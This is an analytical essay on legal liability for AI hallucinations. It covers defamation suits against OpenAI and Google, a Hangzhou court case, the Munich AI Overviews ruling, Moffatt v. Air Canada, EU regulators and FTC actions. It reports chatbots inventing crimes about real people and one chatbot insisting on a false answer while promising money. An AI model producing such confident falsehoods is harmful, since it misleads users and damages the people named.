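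The court also found no evidence that OpenAI was at fault. To show negligence, Walters had to establish what a reasonable publisher would have done and that OpenAI did less, but he offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors and warn users led the industry, and Walters didn't contest this. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would invent things. The court replied that accepting this argument would amount to imposing strict liability.

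Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to meet a harder test called actual malice, which required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. He had failed to show negligence, so he could not show this either.

This part of the ruling depends heavily on the evidence. A plaintiff with an expert could cite methods that OpenAI's own researchers have published, or competing models that guess far less often, and ask why the company didn't do the same. The court didn't have to decide whether such measures were reasonable.

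The court's last ground was that Walters had suffered no damage, as he admitted under oath. Georgia law sometimes presumes damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. OpenAI would therefore have won even if it had never warned anyone. The decision shows that a court can give weight to warnings, but not that warnings would defeat a claim by someone who lost a job.

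### When the company already knows about the problem

Unlike a general warning, a complaint identifies particular false answers, and it can change the case against the company. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the plaintiff says he had been complaining for almost two years.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and was at the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

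Google argued that its disclaimers would stop any reasonable person from relying on the statements, and that they also counted against actual malice. Adams postponed both questions because she had no evidence of the disclaimers' wording or prominence, or of whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She declined Google's request to take judicial notice of their contents. A company that wants credit for a warning may therefore have to prove who saw it, which is easier with one journalist who testifies than with many unidentified users.

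Google also relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while she had only Starbuck's allegations. The law also differs in Delaware, where a plaintiff has to prove only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it. Riehl's disbelief would have been less useful to OpenAI there.

The complaints matter most for actual malice. Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023, after its chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. An employee wrote to him the same day, but told him in February that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawsuit also relies on written notices that Google's legal department received, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of the 22 statements appeared on 14 August. Adams wrote that the people responsible might have been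 told of the same falsehoods in the notices and done nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, he will have evidence that the company knew of the falsehoods, which Walters lacked.

Starbuck is still far from winning. The court didn't have the notices, so Adams was reasoning about what they might contain. Since a chatbot writes each answer afresh, the court may also have to decide how closely a new falsehood must resemble the one reported to the company. If Google heard only that its chatbot had placed Starbuck at the riot, it didn't learn from this that the chatbot would invent an assault.

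Some of his evidence comes from the chatbot. He says it wrote that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google had deliberately designed it to harm people like him. Google objected that he was calling its AI unreliable and then asking the court to believe it. Adams allowed the allegations for now, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. Chatbots readily make up facts about how they work, so these statements may well be hallucinations too.

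Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case. His suit against Google is only at the evidence-gathering stage, and Adams has not decided whether Google is liable or whether its disclaimers will help it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers believed the answer and cancelled contracts because of it. Unlike Walters, it claims a measurable loss, so one reader's scepticism could not decide the case.

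### A warning as one part of reasonable care

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the provider in China's first case about a provider's liability for hallucinations. Neither side appealed, and the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had taken legal effect. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, uses that announcement to explain the court's reasoning.

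A user named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, it insisted that it was right. It promised him 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if it was wrong, and suggested that he take his claim to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise wasn't binding. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a promise itself, and nothing showed that the company had used the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain. The product's unreliability thus helped the company avoid a contract, but whether the company had to compensate Liang for the false information was a separate question.

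On that question the court applied fault-based liability, partly because it regarded the chatbot as a service and not a product. It then divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

- The provider must review illegal and harmful content strictly, but it need not guarantee that every answer is accurate. Chinese rules require effective measures to improve accuracy, and the court thought that checking every answer from a general chatbot was beyond current technology.
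- It must tell users prominently that the content comes from AI and may be wrong. For professional questions that affect someone's safety or property, it must also give conspicuous warnings at the right time and place.
- It must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

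The provider had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the security filings the government requires and used several layers of safeguards. The court found that the provider had met its duty and that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

Under this reasoning, a warning is necessary but not sufficient, because the second part requires notice and the third requires work to improve accuracy. The court also treated a general warning as inadequate for some dangerous questions and expected a more targeted one. Liang's question was about a campus, so the court didn't have to say what warning would be adequate for a question about a drug dose.

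The market average may be a low standard. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, so a provider near the average might meet the standard even if its model gives many false answers that a more cautious model would have withheld. The standard rises as the industry improves, and the court said the duty should adjust as the technology changes. But if companies have little reason to reduce guessing, the average won't improve quickly.

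In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (October 2026), Cai compared the Hangzhou case with three others, one of them also from China. Cai, who manages data privacy and AI governance at the drug company Novartis, sees courts increasingly holding providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. The provider won in Hangzhou, but the court's account of the duty supports this view. The court set out what companies would have to prove in a later case, perhaps against a plaintiff who had been hurt.

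### The argument that users know to check

Google argued in court in Munich that people know they shouldn't blindly trust information from AI and can check the links. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, the city's regional court accepted that this might be true but still ruled against Google (LG München I, 2026).

The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop followed by the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified claims. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, and its first source, a law firm's article, did not mention the plaintiffs.

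Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied by email that it couldn't process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

German law usually protects search engines in such cases. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), platforms are generally liable for other people's content only if they know about a violation and fail to act. Google said it was merely displaying information from other websites. The court disagreed, for several reasons:

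- The overviews summarised and evaluated the sources in their own words, under headings that none of the sources used.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, whereas it can't easily investigate whether a stranger's web page is true.
- People can use the internet perfectly well with ordinary search results, so the law need not protect overviews as it protects search.

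The court was also concerned that, if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy against anyone for a falsehood that took some effort to detect. They had no claim against the law firm, because it had written nothing about them.

It therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability far from ordinary.

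The court's answer to the argument about checking came from press law. A newspaper can be liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself. It found nothing in these overviews to suggest that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check them. (Users could open a box with more information about the source, but only by clicking on three dots beside the overview.)

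A more specific warning might therefore have helped Google. If it had written above the text that it could not confirm any link between the publisher and the other companies, readers might have understood the text differently. But a general notice would probably not have protected Google, because the court also held that whoever makes a false statement isn't usually excused just because readers could disprove it with further research. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone distrusted the overviews and had to check every link. Google can hardly rely in court on users having read the sources when it promotes the feature as a way to save them that trouble.

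PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that Google did win on two statements. One was that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publisher hadn't proved it false. The other was that the publisher sold subscriptions dishonestly. The court said readers might infer this, but neither overview stated it. The publishers together had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

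By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews for the same search had changed, and some told readers not to confuse the business with the dubious one. A targeted warning like this would have helped in January. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had given no binding promise and the error could return. Each further violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

The ruling is interim. The court suggested that a provider might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained. It rejected Google's view that a complaint matters only if the violation is obvious. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, arguing that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

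German courts have not settled the matter. On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI Overviews. The court treated the overviews as a "new search result format", in the words of The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), because overviews draw on outside sources and heavy liability might lead companies to restrict them too much.

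The two rulings are partly compatible because the Berlin court was deciding whether an overview was Google's own commercial communication, and the Munich court whether Google was legally responsible for an invented accusation. But the Berlin judges thought users see an overview as a summary of other people's websites, while the Munich judges thought users see it as a finished answer. The Munich view is more convincing for claims that appear in none of the sources, because a reader who correctly understood the overview as a summary would still be misled about what the sources said.

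Two decisions from September 2025 had taken a similar approach to the Munich court's. In a surgeon's case against Google, the Frankfurt regional court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but it dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. The Hamburg regional court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Grok posted from its own account, which made it harder for xAI to present the statement as someone else's.

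### A customer and the company's own chatbot

The plaintiff in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* lost money after believing a chatbot's false answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, stating that Air Canada gave no reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

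In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt, a customer, about C$650, plus interest and fees. The airline owed its customers reasonable care and had not taken enough to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal also rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Air Canada also argued, much as Google had in Munich, that the correct information was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This reasoning applies better to a company describing its own prices than to a general chatbot, because Air Canada knew its fare policy and only had to state it consistently.

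The airline also mentioned its contract terms but did not provide the relevant part, so the tribunal never decided whether a disclaimer could have protected it. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since it was answering questions before ChatGPT's release. The case is still a problem for businesses that deploy AI, because an airline that warned customers "this chatbot may be wrong about our fares" would have faced the question of why it was using the chatbot to answer questions about them.

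### Which differences come from national law

The table compares the five cases with the most developed reasoning. The entries for *Starbuck* are partly allegations.

| Case | Who suffered harm | Who saw a warning | Earlier complaint to the company | What else the company had done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Nobody, as the plaintiff admitted | The only known reader | None | Took measures its expert called industry-leading | Company won |
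| Hangzhou | Nobody, the court found | The user who sued | He corrected the chatbot during the chat | Used standard accuracy measures | Company won |
| Munich | Two publishers | No warning in the overviews | Letter, email and online form | Changed the overviews later | Company mostly lost |
| *Moffatt* | The customer who sued | No warning at issue | None before the trip | Linked to the correct policy | Company lost |
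| *Starbuck* | The activist, he says | Not yet known | Several, he says, from 2023 | Not yet known | Case continues |

The companies that won had warned the reader, but nobody had lost anything in either case, so the results don't show how much the warnings contributed. A case in which a user who had been clearly warned relied on a false answer and suffered serious harm would be more informative.

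The Georgia and Munich cases differ partly for legal reasons that have little to do with warnings. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The publishers wanted an injunction, which a German court can grant without finding any carelessness. Google told the broadcaster DW that it invests heavily in the quality of its overviews. Evidence of such investment could have defeated the claim in Georgia, but it was largely irrelevant in Munich. The injunction protects the publishers from repetition but doesn't compensate them for lost customers.

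The US Supreme Court has also held that the First Amendment requires public figures to prove actual malice in every state, which is a major obstacle for Starbuck. The Munich court considered freedom of expression too, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and no person was expressing a conviction. It also put the burden of proof on Google for the seriously damaging factual claims. In American cases on matters of public concern, plaintiffs usually have to prove that the statement is false, which can be difficult when it is a vague accusation about unnamed customers.

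If the Munich publishers had sued in Georgia, they would probably have had to show that Google was negligent. Their letter would have helped, since Google had a chance to compare the overview with its sources and didn't. Google could not have relied on a reader like Riehl, who had the real document in front of him. Walters would have had better prospects in Munich than in Georgia, because he could have sought an order forbidding OpenAI to repeat the accusation without proving that it had damaged him. But he would still have had to persuade the court that ChatGPT might repeat the accusation, and that a reader who had just learned that ChatGPT couldn't open the document would take its summary as a statement of fact.

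## What regulators and product law require beyond a warning

A regulator can act before a false answer has harmed someone. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, closed three cases about how chatbot providers inform users about hallucinations. The providers were China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral AI, and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several other companies' chatbots.

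### New notices for Italian users

Each time, the complaint was that the company had not told users clearly enough that its AI could give inaccurate, misleading or invented information. DeepSeek displayed "Generated by AI, for reference only" under the chat box, in English even when the user wrote in Italian. It put a nearly identical sentence in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek thought this was enough. It also said, according to the AGCM's decision (2025), that no AI provider had found a way to remove hallucinations completely and that companies could only reduce them.

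According to the AGCM (2026), Mistral argued that hallucinations were common knowledge, that its help centre had a page about them, and that its chatbot, Le Chat, generally told users when to check an answer or ask a professional. The survey by Kelley and colleagues gives the first point some support. The AGCM never ruled on the argument because it accepted Mistral's offer of new notices.

DeepSeek and NOVA AI also settled by offering commitments, which the AGCM made binding. PPC Land (2026) translates the notices each company promised to show in Italian.

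| Provider | Notice in the chat | Where else it warns users |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" | Sign-up page, and inside answers on sensitive subjects |
| Mistral | "Le Chat may make errors. Check the responses" (in the app, only "Possible errors in responses") | Terms of service, linked from the notice |
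| NOVA AI | "AI responses may not be accurate. Make sure to verify the information is correct" | Sign-up page |

The AGCM preferred DeepSeek's new wording because it contained the word "always" and mentioned inaccuracies. Users still can't tell from these changes which answers to doubt, and the experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect that the changes will lead them to check more.

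The notice inside sensitive answers is closer to a targeted warning, because it appears when someone asks about a drug dose but not when they ask for a poem. DeepSeek's commitments, reproduced in AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), place it at the end of the answer: "This response is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." But the notice is the same whether the dose is right or wrong, and DeepSeek already had an English version of it.

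Only DeepSeek also promised to reduce its errors. It said it would filter unreliable text out of its training data, train the model on specially written questions and answers, penalise hallucinations during reinforcement learning, and prioritise authoritative sources in web searches. These promises are hard to enforce, although they sound like the remedy critics want. DeepSeek set no target, and PPC Land points out that it only has to report that it has taken the measures. In the commitments, DeepSeek describes several of the measures as already taken, including the changes to its reinforcement learning and the addition of live search, which works only if the user presses a button.

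The AGCM welcomed the promise as an experiment but wrote that the new notices and translated terms alone were enough to answer its complaint. This follows from Italy's Consumer Code, which treats choosing to use a chatbot as a commercial decision, even if the chatbot is free, and prohibits companies from leaving out information people need to make that decision. Supplying the missing information remedies the offence, so a company could satisfy the authority without making its model more accurate.

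Italy's competition authority found no infringement and imposed no fines (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026). A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, thought it had jurisdiction over the cases. It classed the chatbots as search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act and reserved the right to act separately. The AGCM disagreed and tested the classification by asking Google and DeepSeek, "Hi, how are you?" Google returned links about a Dalida song with that title in Italian, while DeepSeek replied that it was fine and asked how the user was.

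### The duty to keep personal data accurate

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires more than a warning. Under Article 5(1)(d), an organisation must keep the personal data it uses accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purposes it is used for. The duty covers only information about living people, such as their birthdays, so getting the date of a treaty wrong doesn't breach it.

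The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure who asked ChatGPT for his own birthday. ChatGPT kept giving wrong dates instead of saying that it didn't know. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the data, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*.

The second complaint, by noyb (2025), concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story named his real home town and gave the right number of sons, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to the real one. A neighbour who recognised these details might have found the rest more believable.

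OpenAI's terms warn that its output "may not always be accurate". The group noyb considers this an admission that ChatGPT can't comply with the accuracy principle. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer for the group, said that showing users a "tiny" disclaimer "clearly isn't enough" (Dawn, 2025). The group wants the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model to stop it producing false results about Holmen.

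A ChatGPT taskforce set up by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, published its findings in *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The taskforce wanted providers to tell users explicitly that the text may be "biased or made up", according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It agreed that such measures help people interpret ChatGPT's answers, but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

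This is the clearest statement by any of these regulators that a warning does not replace accuracy, but the law firm William Fry notes that the report gives only "preliminary views", based on investigations up to February 2024. The taskforce didn't say how accurate a chatbot has to be, and the words "reasonable" and "purposes" in Article 5 leave room for argument. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to generate text, not to keep records about people, but that argument is weak when someone asks a plain question about a named person, because the only purpose of the answer is to inform.

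It is also unclear what correcting the data would mean. A newspaper can correct a sentence in its archive, but the story about Holmen probably wasn't stored anywhere in the model before ChatGPT wrote it. According to Global Relay, OpenAI steers people towards erasure when correction isn't technically feasible. One crude form of erasure is to block a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to write certain names, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. A block stops the false story but also suppresses true answers about that person and everyone who shares the name. A model that declined only questions about people on whom it has no information would do less damage.

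Web search also helps prevent errors. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could search the web for him, although noyb says the false information is still in the system.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. OpenAI has an office in Dublin, and under EU rules the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment usually leads a case. noyb tried unsuccessfully to avoid this, arguing that decisions about ChatGPT are made in the United States and that the Dublin office was mostly a sales operation with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn. The Austrian regulator forwarded the first complaint to Ireland, where a complaint-handling unit has had it since January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024). noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. Ireland also took over the Norwegian complaint, which noyb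 listed as pending in late November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025.

A court in Rome has also annulled the one large penalty against OpenAI, a €15 million fine that Italy's privacy regulator imposed in November 2024 for several violations connected with ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026 because the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). So European regulators have said that a warning is not enough, but no provider has yet had to pay a penalty for relying on one.

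### Warnings and safer designs in American law

American product law reached a similar principle long before chatbots, in cases about machines. The most influential statement of it is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the Restatement, though they aren't bound by it.

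Under Section 2, a product can be defective because its maker built it wrongly, designed it badly or failed to give adequate instructions and warnings. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under comment *l*, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", so a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of the product generally has to do so rather than choose a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

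This is the legal version of the hierarchy of controls, and the comment gives similar reasons for it. Some users never see a warning, some don't pay attention, and some aren't motivated enough to follow it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a worker loses his balance on the back step of a moving rubbish truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still sue over the design, because the warning couldn't keep him from slipping and a guard might have saved his foot.

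The previous Restatement, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and heed warnings, so a product that was safe for anyone who followed its warning was not defective. Under that rule, a chatbot with the line "Check important info" would have a good defence, because a user who checks everything properly is safe. Under comment *l* of the current Restatement, the provider also has to explain why it didn't use a safer design.

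The plaintiff has to identify that design, and test results for current models would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro guesses far less than Gemini 3 Pro and answers almost as many questions correctly, so someone injured by an answer from the older model could cite the newer one as a strong example of an alternative that keeps the product useful. But the alternative must have been feasible when the company supplied the product, and a later model doesn't prove that Google could have built it earlier. A plaintiff who pointed to a competitor's more cautious model would have to address the possibility that it gives far fewer correct answers.

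### The EU's new liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Both impose strict liability, but the new one settles an old dispute by counting software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet.

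Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, including its labels and instructions, so a warning can affect whether they find it defective. But the directive's preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning that any answer may be wrong resembles such a list, because it covers every possible error without describing any particular one.

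Contractual disclaimers have even less effect. Article 15 forbids companies to use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person under the directive. If a false answer from Copilot injured a German user in a way the directive covers, the "at your own risk" clause in Copilot's terms would not protect Microsoft. Companies can still divide the cost between themselves, so the liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts could determine whether they or their business customers finally pay.

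The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can choose to remove this defence. Providers that have warned about hallucinations since 2022 will find it hard to use.

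### Whether a false answer is a defect in a product

These rules help someone only if the false answer counts as a product defect, and courts have generally treated information differently from physical things.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. A federal appeals court in California ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability was made for tangible things, and that strict liability for ideas could deter people from publishing them. It also held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate.

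The plaintiffs also argued that the publisher should at least have warned readers not to rely fully on the book. The court replied that a publisher would have to study a book's contents to know what warnings it needed. It also said the publisher didn't need to give a general notice that it hadn't checked the book, because it had never guaranteed the contents. Under *Winter*, a company that merely distributes information may owe readers neither accuracy nor a warning.

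The court made an exception for aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product. A chatbot is software, but much of its output resembles the text of the mushroom book. A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She let product liability claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

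In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A column in the Austrian paper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and that the paper it was printed on had not harmed her. She could still sue under national rules on negligence or contract.

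*Krone* interpreted the 1985 directive, which covered only physical goods and electricity. The new directive covers software, but under its preamble, information such as the contents of an e-book is not a product. A provider will cite this passage to argue that its chatbot's answers are information too.

The better view may depend on who made the mistake. If a botanist writes that a death cap is edible and a publisher sells the text as an e-book, the reading software has worked correctly. If an app made only to identify mushrooms from photographs calls a death cap edible, the error comes from the software. A general chatbot resembles the app in that no outside author wrote the sentence, but it resembles the publisher when it accurately repeats a false web page. The directive's treatment of related services supports this distinction, because it counts the traffic data supplied to a navigation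 system as part of the product. But the EU court hasn't yet decided how the new rules apply to a chatbot's answer.

Even if every false answer were a defect, most claims would fail because product liability law covers only certain kinds of harm. The EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. American product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, and usually excludes purely financial losses.

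| What the false answer leads to | Does the EU directive cover this harm? |
|---|---|
| A user takes the wrong dose of a medicine and becomes ill | Yes |
| A user runs a faulty command that deletes family photographs | Yes |
| A user misses a tax deadline and pays a €5,000 penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An employer believes an invented accusation and rejects an applicant | No, unless the applicant suffers medically recognised harm |
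| A company loses customers | No, because only individuals can claim |

None of the five plaintiffs whose court cases depended on warnings or correct links would have had a good claim under the directive. Moffatt lost money on a flight, the Munich publishers were companies, Walters and Starbuck complained about damage to their reputations, and Liang had suffered no harm. The directive would help most with medical errors, which strict filtering is also best suited to prevent.

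The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, which might have helped some people who suffered other kinds of harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those people have to rely on national law, as the Munich publishers did.

### Accuracy and disclosure under the AI Act

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act sets a general accuracy requirement for some AI systems that applies before anyone complains. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 9 follows the same order as safety engineers do. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and give users information and training.

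High-risk systems include those that companies sell for ranking job applicants, assessing credit or helping judges research the law. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because someone asks it a medical or legal question. But a firm that turned one into a tool for ranking applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on these duties itself.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Until those dates, the Act doesn't require any particular level of accuracy, even from these systems.

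Disclosure rules under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules don't require a company to say that the content may be false. "You are chatting with an AI" would satisfy the first duty, although the Italian authority considered a notice with much the same content too vague under consumer law.

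Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have had further duties since August 2025. They must give firms that build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. A bank that deploys a chatbot should therefore learn more about its weaknesses than customers will from the warning under the chat box.

### When a company advertises its accuracy

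The United States has no comparable federal law on AI accuracy. Its regulators have mostly acted against companies that claimed more accuracy for their products than they could show.

At least four large Texas hospitals used a generative AI tool from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent, or fewer than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement after an investigation found that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to support the claim. It must also tell customers about known harmful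 uses of its products.

Verifying the claim would have taken a great deal of work. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate of one in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, and the result would hold only if the checkers missed nothing. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe".

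The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, has taken similar action. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC said the company had never tested whether its AI's work was as good as a human lawyer's. Under a settlement finalised in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. Later that year the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The agency said independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general text, little better than chance.

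In these cases the FTC objected to the advertising and left the companies free to sell an inaccurate product if they described it honestly. Workado could have sold the same detector as 53 percent accurate. This approach usefully limits the practice, criticised by Wachter and colleagues, of advertising a research assistant and disowning its answers in the small print. It works best against precise claims. A company that publishes an error rate has to be able to defend it, while one that says only that its chatbot "can make mistakes" will never be caught in a false statement. Companies are therefore safest with a vague notice unless they have a duty to publish error rates, such as the one the AI Act will impose on high-risk systems.
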